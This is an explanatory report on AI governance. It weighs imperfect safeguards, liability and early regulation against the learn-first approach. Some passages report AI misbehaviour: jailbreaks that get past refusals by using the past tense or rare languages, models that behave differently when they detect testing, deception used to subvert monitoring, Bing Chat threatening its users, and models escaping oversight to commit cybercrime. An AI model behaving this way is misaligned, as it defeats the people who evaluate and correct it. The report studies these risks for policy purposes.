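# Imperfect Safeguards and the Timing of AI Governance Controls

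## What an imperfect safeguard is, and when controls can apply

A safeguard is any technical or organisational measure meant to make harm from an AI system less likely or less severe. Examples include a filter that blocks requests for weapon designs and a team that watches for misuse. A governance control is a rule, set by law or company policy, that requires a safeguard, a test, a report or an approval. No safeguard in use today is perfect. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research written with guidance from over 100 experts, concludes that even combinations of safeguards are not perfectly reliable.

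People who work on AI governance disagree about whether controls should begin before any accident has happened or after accidents have shown what needs controlling. They also disagree about how good a safeguard must be to be worth having, given that some harm will get past it. The two questions are connected because early controls have to rely on safeguards that people have had little time to test.

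The leading developers faced both issues in late 2026. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some sources thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models (the most capable of their time) for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The record supports this, since Mills attributes several serious security incidents, including a hack of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, to models that no company had released. Deployment therefore means putting a system to real use, whether by the public, by selected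 customers or inside the company that built it.

### The points at which a control can act

Lawyers and economists usually divide controls into those that apply before harm (*ex ante*), such as testing and licensing, and those that apply after it (*ex post*), such as liability, recalls and new rules. This division is too coarse for AI, because a developer may use a model internally before releasing it and may keep changing it afterwards. Controls can apply to the same model at five points.

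**Before training**, a model's abilities are partly guesswork, so a control has to rely on something measurable in advance, usually computing power. Under the EU's AI Act, as the European Commission's *Article 52* page summarises it, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets a set computing threshold, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. The threshold is 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps in training. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the duty extends to the planning phase, because developers allocate computing power before a large training run and can foresee meeting the threshold. Notification doesn't stop anything by itself, but it helps a regulator identify which models to examine.

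Controls can apply before a company uses a model internally. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they review their risk assessments and safeguards before they deploy a frontier model or "use it extensively internally". The word "extensively" seems to allow a small staff trial without that review. The law also requires companies to address the risk that a model gets around internal oversight, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

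Before public release, the usual control is an evaluation, a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Several developers have tied evaluations to "if-then" commitments. For instance, if a model can give novices real help with biological weapons, the company adds stronger security and monitoring. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies could not rule out that their new models had crossed such a threshold, so they released them with heightened safeguards as a precaution. Some company frameworks also call for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

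**During use.** AI companies publish rules of acceptable use and often disable the accounts of people they find using a model for crime. These controls use evidence from real users, which no test before release can supply. But they act only after someone has begun to attempt misuse, and some misuse is hard to spot, especially when a user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces.

**After harm.** California requires developers to report critical safety incidents to its Office of Emergency Services. According to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025), these include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. They also include a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's monitoring in a way that shows increased catastrophic risk, so a few reports may arrive before anyone is hurt. The public cannot obtain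 the reports through records requests (CalMatters, 2025). They go to the legislature and the governor, possibly with trade secrets redacted. Liability is the older control that applies after harm. Whether it suits AI is unsettled, because harm is hard to trace to a particular design choice and the developer, the application builder, the deploying business and the user share responsibility.

Most of what a developer can do to control an open-weight model has to happen before release. Once the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers produced by training, which are enough to run it), anyone can copy the model, remove its safeguards and run it where nobody is monitoring, and the developer cannot recall it.

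### Three ways to be imperfect

An imperfect safeguard is one that leaves some harm possible because it covers only part of the risk, sometimes fails, or has not been shown to work. These are different defects, and evidence about one is of little use in judging the others.

Partial coverage is the easiest kind of imperfection to see. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a think tank's briefing on the report of the same name, reports that only 3% of 375 surveyed biological AI tools have any safeguards. Among the highest-performing tools, 23% have high potential for misuse, and most of those are fully open-source. However good the safeguards on the 3% are, a person who wants to avoid them can choose from many tools that have none. Company frameworks have similar gaps. Most concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour, and give less attention to harms such as sexual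 imagery made without the subject's consent.

A safeguard fails occasionally when it covers a danger but does not stop it every time. Chatbots trained to refuse harmful requests mostly do so, but researchers have got past the refusals by putting a request into the past tense or writing it in a language rare in the training data. Bengio and colleagues found that the success rate of such attacks had been falling but was still relatively high. The standard response is defence in depth, which combines several safeguards so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. Its weakness is common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail at once for the same reason.

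A safeguard's effect is unproven when nobody knows how well it works. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. There are no standardised external audits of whether companies follow these frameworks. There is also little evidence of what the frameworks achieve in practice, though they may be working well. Testing does not always settle the question, because models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use and may behave differently in each.

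One safeguard can have all three defects. Developers can filter the training data so that a model never learns, say, the virology that would help someone build a weapon. That filter does nothing to prevent cyberattacks, and it misses some of the documents it should remove. Filtering also seems to work for broad fields of knowledge but is less effective against narrower behaviours. Researchers do not yet fully understand how the data shapes what a model can do.

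### Expected harm

A short formula shows what an imperfect safeguard can be worth:

expected harm = N × p × (1 − e) × H

Residual risk is the risk that remains with safeguards in place. It equals N × p × (1 − e) × H, where N is the number of dangerous uses in a period, p is the chance that each one causes harm if nothing stops it, e is the share of that harm the safeguard stops, and H is the size of the harm when it happens. Suppose there are 1,000 dangerous uses a year, each with a 1% chance of causing harm. Without a safeguard, they cause an average of 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 harmful events a year. A safeguard that stops 90% of these reduces the average to 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 1, so the residual risk is 1 × H a year.

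The formula sets no minimum standard for a safeguard. One that stops only 10% would still prevent one event a year in this example. A safeguard is worth having whenever the harm it prevents, N × p × e × H, is greater than what people give up for it. Besides money, they give up the computing power needed to filter a model's inputs and outputs, and some legitimate safety research, which the hunt for malicious users sometimes obstructs.

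Each kind of imperfection affects e. If a safeguard covers half of the dangerous uses and stops 90% of those, then e is 0.5 × 0.9, or 45%, and the number of events a year falls only from 10 to 5.5. If the effect is unproven, e is a range. A safeguard that might stop anywhere from none to 90% of the harm leaves between one and ten events a year, and a regulator has to decide without knowing where in that range the true number lies.

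The result of this calculation is an average, which can look reassuring even when the chance of disaster is still high. If the 1,000 uses are independent, the 90% safeguard cuts the chance of at least one harmful event in a year from near certainty to about 63%. That is a fine improvement when the harm is a fraud or a leak of personal data, but it is nowhere near enough when a society could not recover from the harm.

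The calculation also assumes that N and p stay the same when e changes, but people may change their behaviour in response to a safeguard. False confidence is the belief that a system is safer than it is, caused by the presence of a safeguard, test or approval. Risk compensation is people taking more risks because they feel better protected. If the 90% safeguard encouraged a company to deploy a model so widely that dangerous uses rose from 1,000 to 10,000, the expected number of events would return to ten a year. With a weaker safeguard of e = 50%, dangerous uses would only have to double to cancel out the benefit. Whether people react on anything like this scale is an empirical question that can't be settled with the formula.

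### The Collingridge dilemma and the evidence dilemma

Using the formula also requires estimating its terms, which nobody can do early in the life of a technology. This is half of a problem that the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). His best-known sentence on it, reproduced in Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma*, begins, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". He went on to say that by the time the need is plain, change has become expensive, difficult and slow.

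The dilemma is that a government can easily redirect a technology only while it is small and malleable, before its harmful effects have appeared and anyone can say which direction would be better. By the time the effects are visible, the technology is harder to redirect because firms have invested in it, other technologies depend on it, and the people who profit from it will defend it.

Collingridge proposed ways to keep technology controllable, but Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, point out that later writers cite his dilemma far more often than they engage with his answers to it. He favoured decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and undo easily. He also recommended keeping several technical options open, so that society does not come to depend on one, and he preferred many small units to a few very large ones that need specialised and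 expensive infrastructure. Frontier AI is close to the opposite of what he advised, because it relies on giant data centres and a handful of models underlie a great many applications.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, draws on four decades of experience to partly rebut the dilemma. A new technology does not always bring a new kind of risk. For example, a new type of factory may emit a pollutant whose effects regulators already know. Civil aviation and nuclear power are harder to control because their worst accidents are rare and have complicated causes, yet both have good safety records, which the article attributes to redundant safety systems and a small number of competent operators. Control remains difficult, according to the article, for newly identified causes of harm, risks that depend heavily on how people respond to an innovation, and capabilities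 that are diffuse and weakly defined. General-purpose AI fits that list rather well, so although the article shows that the dilemma can be softened, it is less reassuring about AI than about aircraft.

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in AI policy. AI systems gain new abilities from month to month, while evidence about their risks is slow to emerge and hard to assess, and major legislation usually takes years. Policymakers who act too early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Rules that use training compute as a threshold show how an early measure can fall short, because developers have since found ways to improve a model by using more computing power when it answers, which the threshold does not count.

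The two dilemmas overlap, but they differ on whether waiting brings clarity. In Collingridge's dilemma, people eventually learn what is wrong with a technology, but by then they cannot easily change it. In the evidence dilemma, knowledge may never catch up, because the system that researchers studied last year is no longer the one in use.

Some people argue that governments and developers should put controls in place before the first serious accident, even if those controls have known faults, because preventing some harm is better than preventing none, and waiting may leave it too late. Others would rather learn from experience first and make corrections afterwards, because rules written before the problems are understood are likely to target the wrong ones and be hard to remove. A third group argues that a weak safeguard can leave people worse off than none if it leads them to build, release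 or rely on systems they would otherwise have treated with caution.

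## The case for controls before the first accident

Anyone who wants rules before an accident has to explain why the threat of a lawsuit is not enough. A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes already has a reason to be careful, and the government doesn't have to guess what might go wrong. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identifies four things that determine how well liability works: whether companies or the government know more about the risk, whether a company could escape a lawsuit, what each system costs to run, and whether a company could pay for the harm.

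Suppose a company spends x on care, and an accident causing harm h then has probability p(x), which falls as x rises. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) explains that the best level of care for society minimizes x + p(x)h. A company that must always pay for the harm minimizes the same total, so it takes the right amount of care without being told to. This stops being true if the company misjudges p(x), can pay only part of h, or has a good chance of not being sued.

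### Shavell's conditions applied to frontier AI

Early rules look weakest on knowledge of the risk, because developers know far more about their models than any government does. Logue (2016), in *In Praise of (Some) Ex Post Regulation*, argues that penalties after harm suit large, sophisticated companies that understand their own risks better than the government and have the money to pay. A regulator who acts after the event only has to measure the harm, not predict it.

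Penalties after harm still require prediction, though. The company has to do it, and AI developers are not especially good at it. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) point out in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* that neither technologists nor policymakers can reliably predict what AI systems will be able to do. One of their examples is OpenAI's o3 model, which solved over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. Earlier models had solved 2%, and the mathematician Terence Tao had expected the problems to remain beyond AI for several years. So AI developers have an advantage in knowledge, but a smaller one than a car maker would have.

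One argument for early rules is that a developer may escape liability after an accident. A victim who sues for negligence has to show that the developer was careless, but the developer holds the evidence about its design, training and safety choices. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for AI regulation, calls this an impossible burden in its summary of a model bill on strict liability, under which a company pays for harm whether or not it was careless. Its companion summary on product liability adds that courts are unsure whether an AI model is a product at all (Future of Life Institute, 2026). The institute also objects that developers use contracts to shift responsibility onto smaller companies, which have little ability to test or fix the underlying model.

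The Institute uses these points to argue for stronger liability as well as early testing. Strict liability would spare victims from proving carelessness, but they would still have to prove that the developer caused their loss. That could be very difficult if a stranger had modified an open-weight model, or if a criminal had used several models along with ordinary software. The textbook remedy is to raise the damages. Shavell shows that if only one injurer in four ever has to pay, damages of four times the harm restore the right incentive, but this works only for a company that can afford to pay that much.

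Either liability or regulation could cost less to run. A liability system costs money only when someone suffers harm, while a regulator has to pay inspectors even in years when no one does. But lawsuits are expensive. Shavell cites estimates that legal and other costs come to a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. Frontier AI probably costs less to supervise than most dangerous activities because so few companies develop it.

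Shavell thought his four conditions justified direct regulation of activities with large hazards to health or the environment, and liability for most ordinary accidents. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) finds that each method falls short when used alone, because regulators know too little about the risk and companies may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay. Using both is generally best. His work therefore supports adding early controls to liability rather than replacing it, though some campaigners want to go further.

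### When a company cannot pay

Ability to pay is the condition that matters most for very large accidents. Suppose an AI company with $1 billion of assets plans to deploy a model that has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm. A $50 million precaution would eliminate the risk. The expected harm is 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million, so the precaution is worth twice its price.

The company, however, can lose only its $1 billion of assets. If the accident happens, it goes bankrupt, and the victims or taxpayers bear the other $9 billion. Its expected liability is 1% of $1 billion, or $10 million, so it declines to spend $50 million on the precaution. Only a company with at least $5 billion of assets would find the precaution worth buying.

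Courts cannot correct this by imposing larger penalties. The Regulatory Review's *The Case for Regulating Before Harms Occur* explains that penalties of $11 million and $100 million are the same to a company with $10 million in assets, because either would put it out of business.

A control that applies before harm avoids the difficulty because the company has to pay much less, and pays while it still has money. In Logue's illustration, a product has a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing $10 million of harm, so each unit sold carries an expected cost of $100. A company with $2 million of assets will act as though the cost were $20. A tax of $100 a unit would make it account for the full cost, and so would an order to fit a $75 safety device, backed by a penalty large enough to deter violations. In the AI example, a government could charge the company $100 million to deploy the model without the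 precaution, or require the precaution, and the company can afford either.

The leading AI developers are worth far more than the $1 billion company in the example, so liability may give them a good enough incentive to guard against accidents of that size. But a $1 trillion company could pay for at most a tenth of a $10 trillion catastrophe, just as a $1 billion company could pay for at most a tenth of a $10 billion one. Much of an AI company's value also consists of expected future profits, which might vanish in the week of the accident, so victims could collect less than the share price suggests. And if developers pass liability down to small businesses by contract, the companies least able to pay the damages may be the ones that owe them.

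### Galle on managers, lobbying and rough estimates

The fullest general defence of acting early is *In Praise of Ex Ante Regulation* (2015), by Brian Galle, a law professor at Georgetown. Galle argued against what he saw as a scholarly consensus in favour of incentives that apply after harm. He relied partly on the inability-to-pay problem, which is worst where owners have limited liability, but also gave reasons why even a rich company may ignore a distant penalty.

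One reason for controls before an accident is that the managers who make a company's decisions may have left by the time a penalty arrives. A manager who gets a bonus for launching a product this year has little personal reason to worry about a judgment eight years from now. In his reply to Galle, Logue disputes that any such consensus exists but accepts this as a serious limitation of penalties imposed after harm. He prefers compulsory insurance as the remedy.

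Lobbying can also weaken the threat of penalties. A government may sincerely promise heavy penalties, then find them politically difficult to impose once the harm has happened. The Regulatory Review cites the bank HSBC, which some experts believe avoided criminal prosecution over alleged money laundering because a full penalty would have damaged the wider economy. Companies that foresee such leniency will discount the threat from the beginning. An AI developer could be in the same position if hospitals, banks and government departments all ran on its models.

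The weakness of early controls is that regulators have to estimate harm before it occurs. An estimate that is too high discourages useful activity, and one that is too low permits too much harm. Galle's most useful finding, based on mathematical simulations, is that these estimates do not need to be precise. If regulators can sort activities correctly into two or three broad categories of harm, they can remove as much as 90% of the inefficiency.

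That number is encouraging, but it depends on regulators being able to sort activities by how much damage they do, which is hard for AI. Galle applied his ideas to obesity, bank failures and the finances of US states, where regulators have long experience of which activities do more damage. AI regulators would have to sort models without a comparable record. They now sort mostly by training compute, which may put some models in the wrong category.

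### Harm that nobody can undo

Paying for an accident does not undo it. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that waiting has a value of its own when a decision is irreversible and better information is coming. Arrow and Fisher considered the development of natural land, which a government can postpone but cannot reverse. The same reasoning applies to any step with permanent consequences.

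Suppose that deploying an AI system now brings a gain of 10, with a 5% chance that the system is dangerous and causes a loss of 100. Deploying now is worth 10 − (0.05 × 100) = 5 on average, so a decision-maker who looked only at that average would go ahead. Now suppose that waiting a year reduces the gain to 6 but reveals whether the system is dangerous. The decision-maker can then deploy it only if it is safe, which makes waiting worth 0.95 × 6 = 5.7 on average. This is more than the 5 from deploying now, even though the delay reduces the gain by 40%.

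The case for waiting here depends on irreversibility. If the operator could withdraw a dangerous system quickly enough to limit the loss to 20, deploying at once would be worth 10 − (0.05 × 20) = 9, and waiting would be a mistake.

The calculation also assumes that people can discover the danger without deploying the system. If they learn nothing during the year, they will deploy the dangerous system anyway, only later, and waiting will be worth just 6 − 5 = 1. With imperfect tests, the value of waiting falls somewhere in between. On these numbers, waiting is the better choice only if the tests catch a dangerous system at least about 85% of the time. Some dangers, such as a model's ability to explain how to make a weapon, may show up well in a laboratory. A year's delay might reveal little about dangers that depend on how millions of people use a model, or on how it behaves when it detects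 no sign of testing.

Kolt and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by treating AI systems and their surroundings as a complex system, in which many parts interact and a small fault can spread. A defect in one widely used model, for example, can appear in every application built on it. They argue that the case for strong intervention in such systems may weaken with time, much as in Collingridge's dilemma. They compare this to a pandemic, in which closing borders works best before the disease has spread, when officials know least about it.

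The comparison with infectious disease is helpful but limited. Epidemiologists know that infections multiply, and roughly how, but nobody has shown that harm from AI would spread in the same way. Kolt and colleagues say only that a similar dynamic could apply. They also want early rules to change as evidence arrives, which requires governments to be willing and able to change them.

### Demands for evidence as a way to delay

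Opponents of early rules often say that AI policy should follow the evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) agrees that evidence is indispensable but argues that a high standard of proof can prevent that evidence from ever appearing, since companies control much of the information and have reasons not to share it.

In February 2023 Microsoft launched Bing Chat, an AI search assistant that sometimes became aggressive and threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what had caused them, so other developers could not learn from the episode. Companies may also avoid creating evidence in the first place. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning businesses that if an engineer describes a hazard in an email, an opposing lawyer may later read it to a jury. This makes it even easier for companies to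 escape lawsuits, since the documents victims would need may not exist.

Even honest research produces a lopsided picture. Developers can fairly easily find and train away openly offensive statements about a group of people, for example, but subtler biases persist in the same models and are harder to measure. Rare disasters are also absent from the record until they happen. The space shuttle *Challenger* completed nine successful flights, which encouraged engineers to neglect safety warnings before the tenth.

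Casper and colleagues then describe the debates over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, in which the affected industries promoted doubtful science and insisted there was not yet enough evidence to act. A cancer doctor told the US Congress in 1965 not to act on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called climate science too uncertain to justify drastic action. Casper and colleagues print these remarks beside a 2024 letter from members of Congress who opposed a California AI bill, and invite readers to guess which is which. They also quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who decided after leaving the company that a demand for scientific proof "is always a formula for inaction and delay".

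The history is a good reason to ask who is calling for more evidence. Casper and colleagues report that five of the seventeen people who wrote a prominent paper on evidence-based AI policy had undisclosed ties to for-profit companies, although a later version mentioned unlisted affiliations in general terms. They also warn against treating everyone who favours evidence-based policy as part of one camp. But the history doesn't show whether the sceptics are wrong about AI, because it includes tobacco and fossil fuels only because their dangers turned out to be real. A fair test would also count the times when people asked for more evidence, waited, and found that the feared harm never came.

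Casper and colleagues' proposal is stronger than the analogy because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation and requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They concede that poor understanding of a risk can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing knowledge.

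They list 15 measures of this kind. Governments would set up institutes to study AI risks, and developers would register frontier systems even if they planned to use them only internally. Developers would also have to:

- assess the risks themselves and have an independent third party assess them too;
- document their security measures, their use of computing power and any procedures for shutting a system down;
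- monitor systems after deployment and report serious incidents;
- label AI-generated content.

Whistleblowers would have legal protection, the public would see redacted versions of the documents, and courts could compare a developer's records with those of its competitors, which is meant to deter careless record-keeping. By Casper and colleagues' count, the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15 measures in February 2025, and the United States had adopted one. California has since introduced some of them, including incident reports.

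Critics might object that reporting rules create burdensome paperwork and lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues answer that the largest developers have already promised to do the most demanding items on the list. They add that legislators would pass stricter rules only if they found the reports persuasive, and that a democracy should not need protection from information. This reply is fair, but it mostly leaves out smaller developers, who have made no such promises and have fewer staff to write reports.

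### Who wants early controls in late 2026

On 16 September 2026 a coalition of 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to the leaders and members of the US Senate. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published the letter, whose broad range of signatories includes Consumer Reports, Common Cause, the Institute for Family Studies and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. They want the government, rather than AI companies, to set binding safety standards for advanced AI. They also want compulsory, independent evaluations of models before deployment, "both internally and externally", and ask Congress to leave states free to pass stricter laws.

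The signatories base their case partly on whistleblowers' accounts, a wave of incidents involving multiple AI agents in the summer of 2026, and cases in which models escaped human oversight and even committed cybercrimes. So in one sense the first accidents have already happened, and the signatories want controls in place before a catastrophic one.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a draft law by Hamza Chaudhry dated 4 December 2026, followed less than three months later. It would require independent safety testing before anyone uses or deploys AI systems that could enable cyberattacks, help build chemical or biological weapons, or evade human control, and it would ban the most dangerous systems. The Institute had already recommended licences for the most advanced systems in 2024. Under that proposal, developers would have to prove that a system was fit for release,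 much as drug companies do for a new medicine.

These proposals go well beyond what Casper and colleagues defend. Independent testing would produce evidence, but binding standards and bans are substantive rules, which need a stronger justification. That has to come from the arguments about irreversible harm and companies that cannot pay for the damage they cause, which apply mainly to catastrophes. These arguments give much less support to early bans on AI systems whose worst failures are small and easy to fix.

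### Why they accept imperfect controls

The coalition describes its demands as a "minimum threshold". Its members know that Congress will not produce a complete system of regulation at the first attempt, and they would rather have an incomplete one than keep relying on voluntary promises.

The company with $1 billion of assets shows why requiring an imperfect precaution can be sensible. Suppose the only precaution available costs $20 million and removes half of the risk. It reduces expected harm by $50 million, so it is well worth its cost. But the company would save only $5 million in expected liability, so it would turn the precaution down. Imperfect precautions can be worth requiring for the same reason as perfect ones, and companies may be just as unwilling to adopt them voluntarily.

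Regulators in other fields routinely accept rough rules. Logue, though sympathetic to penalties imposed after harm, says that direct orders work especially well as a minimum level of protection. Fire codes require a certain number of exits and safe electrical wiring, and car makers must fit seatbelts and airbags. None of these measures prevents every death, but almost every building or car is better with them, so the regulator doesn't need to study each one.

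Casper and colleagues defend compute thresholds on similar grounds. They accept that computing power is a poor measure of danger, but it may be the only workable one until governments have agencies that can evaluate AI systems well. If the rule only requires registration, then at worst a mistake means that the developer of a harmless model has to register it. The same threshold would be much harder to defend as the basis for a ban.

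All of this assumes that imperfect controls do not breed false confidence.

### The objection that nobody knows what to require

A law can require an independent assessor to test every frontier model for loss of control even if nobody knows how to do the test. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned in June that a proposed federal framework depended on things that do not yet exist, including evaluation methods, ways to measure loss of control or a model's ability to improve itself, and a supply of certified assessors. Building them will take years.

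Regulators' lack of knowledge is a serious problem for detailed technical standards. As Logue explains, a regulator who orders companies to use a particular technology has to know how well it works, what it costs, and whether another approach would do better. No regulator knows these things for most frontier AI safeguards. An order made without this knowledge might also discourage companies from looking for a better method after they comply.

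If developers bore the burden of proof, as the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2024, the government would no longer have to specify the right test in advance, because each developer would have to propose its own evidence of safety. But somebody would still have to judge that evidence, and competent assessors would still be scarce. An assessor who could not tell good evidence from bad would have to approve or reject almost everything.

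The objection is much weaker against rules that produce information. A government does not need to know which safeguards work before it requires developers to register their models, report incidents, protect whistleblowers and give outside researchers access. The information would help it decide what a later technical standard should contain.

The Institute for Security and Technology was more worried about the order of events than about early action. It feared that a federal law might cancel state AI laws on the day it took effect, years before the tests and assessors meant to replace them were ready, leaving a gap with no working rules. The coalition's request that Congress preserve state laws would avoid that gap. Others think the missing tests are a reason to stop. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders has published a summary of a bill that would pause advanced AI development until a new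 federal regulator had clear rules and a review process in place.

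## The case for learning first and correcting afterwards

If nobody yet knows which safeguards work, a government can require very little and let people find out through use. Supporters of this approach accept that new technology can cause harm, but they think societies become safer mainly by trying things, making mistakes and fixing them, and that a government that prevents the mistakes also prevents people from learning from them.

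### Wildavsky on trial and error

*Searching for Safety* (1988), by the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, is the classic defence of this position. It contrasts anticipation, which means predicting a danger and preventing it, with resilience, which means learning from errors and recovering in better shape. Wildavsky agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but he thought resilience usually worked better.

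Wildavsky and Wildavsky explain in *Risk and Safety* that anticipation requires a government to know what will go wrong, how likely it is, and how to prevent it without making things worse. Resilience depends less on foresight and more on general resources, such as wealth, knowledge and capable organisations, which people can use on problems they did not expect. Resources that a society spends on preventing a predicted harm are no longer available when a different one arrives.

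Suppose that exactly one of ten equally likely and equally damaging accidents will happen, and that a government has $30 million to spend. It can buy three precautions at $10 million each, each of which fully prevents one kind of accident, or it can spend all the money on an emergency service that halves the damage from any accident. If officials cannot tell which accident is coming, the precautions prevent 30% of the expected damage and the emergency service prevents 50%. If they can narrow the list to five, the precautions prevent 60% and are the better purchase.

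Wildavsky made a similar exception. *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, a review essay by Short (1990), reports that he preferred anticipation only when people can predict a change well and know what to do about it. When either kind of knowledge is missing, he thought, prevention may do more harm than good.

Prevention can do harm that is hard to see. According to the website Contemporary Thinkers, Wildavsky argued that banning a slightly toxic chemical with a long record of use may lead people to replace it with one they understand less well. Rules also cost money that people could otherwise use to buy healthier food, live in safer neighbourhoods and see doctors more often. According to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Risks in the Modern World*, Wildavsky concluded that a safety rule must at least save more people than it kills.

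Short accepted much of this but thought Wildavsky went too far. Wildavsky had argued that the safety benefits of new things must outweigh their dangers, because society keeps getting safer even as new hazards appear. Short replied that scientists find many of the "new" hazards in things people already use, and that public health improved partly because governments actively looked for them. He also objected that Wildavsky added up benefits and harms across society and paid little attention to who received which.

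### Thierer on permission

The American policy analyst Adam Thierer applied similar reasoning to digital technology in his book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argued that people should be free by default to try new technologies and business models, and that anyone who wants to stop them should have to show that serious harm is likely. His main example was the internet, where the US government in the 1990s let companies launch online services without prior approval and left most problems to existing law.

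Thierer objects that rules built on worst-case scenarios also prevent the best outcomes. Officials have more reason to fear approving something bad than blocking something good, because voters can see an accident but not a useful product that nobody was allowed to build.

Thierer makes an exception for harms that are highly probable, immediate, irreversible or catastrophic. Campaigners for early AI controls say they are worried about these harms, so the exception could cover much of what they want. They and Thierer disagree mostly about who has to prove that the danger is real.

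### AI as a normal technology

In 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the fullest version of this position for AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they had redesigned their buildings and reorganised their workers, which took nearly 40 years. Similarly, although 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. If organisations adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous, there should be time to notice and correct them.

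Narayanan and Kapoor think that controls imposed before harm occurs suit AI poorly because its risks are so hard to determine before deployment. They want governments to concentrate on resilience, by which they mean acting in advance to limit the damage when something goes wrong. Their proposals include early warning systems, compulsory incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. Casper and colleagues, who favour early controls, want several of the same measures. The two sides disagree about licences for powerful models and restrictions on open-weight ones, which Narayanan and Kapoor oppose.

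Opponents of AI restrictions object partly because harmful requests often look the same as harmless ones. A request for a persuasive email could come from someone selling shoes or someone stealing passwords. Email filters, secure browsers and trained staff can stop the theft whoever wrote the message. Restrictions could also leave a few companies in control of the technology, so that a flaw in one model would affect every application built on it.

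Kapoor and Narayanan's later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, supports this argument with the history of computer security. Early internet worms caused billions of dollars of damage, and teenagers brought down major websites. Governments did not restrict access to computers in response. Instead, software companies paid people to report flaws, tested their products automatically and improved how they issued patches. Tools that could find flaws on a scale no human could match were free to everyone for years and became mainly a defensive technology.

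Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that keeping the best models out of public hands would gain only a few months, since open-weight models are not far behind. They admit that the period of adjustment may be painful, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended. They also admit that the US government has done little to build resilience, which requires legislation, money and cooperation between agencies. This is a serious weakness in their plan, because a policy of correcting mistakes afterwards does not work if the government does not correct them.

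Supporters can point out that foresight has already failed in AI policy. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) found that nearly every major regulation in force or in draft relied on the assumption behind compute thresholds, that models improve mainly through larger training runs, which was already going out of date. The EU had also written its law about "models" just as "systems" and "agents" were becoming important sources of risk. However, Caputo recommended more transparency and a wider choice of things to monitor, and did not conclude that governments should wait.

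Narayanan and Kapoor restated their position in November 2026, when they and Rishi Bommasani announced a new research organisation. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. They also take seriously the possibility of recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research, and plan to measure progress towards it as an early warning. In the 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor had simply rejected scenarios of a sudden takeoff. The three still expect human and organisational change to set the pace, but they say institutions need serious reform to keep up, and they call resilience the most neglected defence.

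Kapoor and colleagues are therefore now relying on society to adopt AI slowly, rather than on AI itself to develop slowly, and there is recent evidence against that too. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky conclude in *Load-Bearing* (2026) that AI is rapidly becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the United States, and that adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks. Slow adoption offers even less protection against attackers, who, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge, can do harm without first reorganising a company. It also would not have prevented the 2026 security incidents involving unreleased models.

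### When waiting teaches nothing

The irreversibility argument for delay instead supports deployment when a danger shows up only in use, because a developer that waits learns nothing about it and also gives up the benefits.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best example is a tool from the health software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. The old records used for testing included that information, but it could not help a doctor who had not yet made the diagnosis.

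Other failures went unnoticed for simpler reasons. Microsoft's developers did not expect people to hold long conversations with the Bing chatbot, and Google seems never to have tried its Gemini image generator on historical figures. Because a few more days of testing could have exposed both problems, these examples are weaker evidence for learning through release and support better testing just as much.

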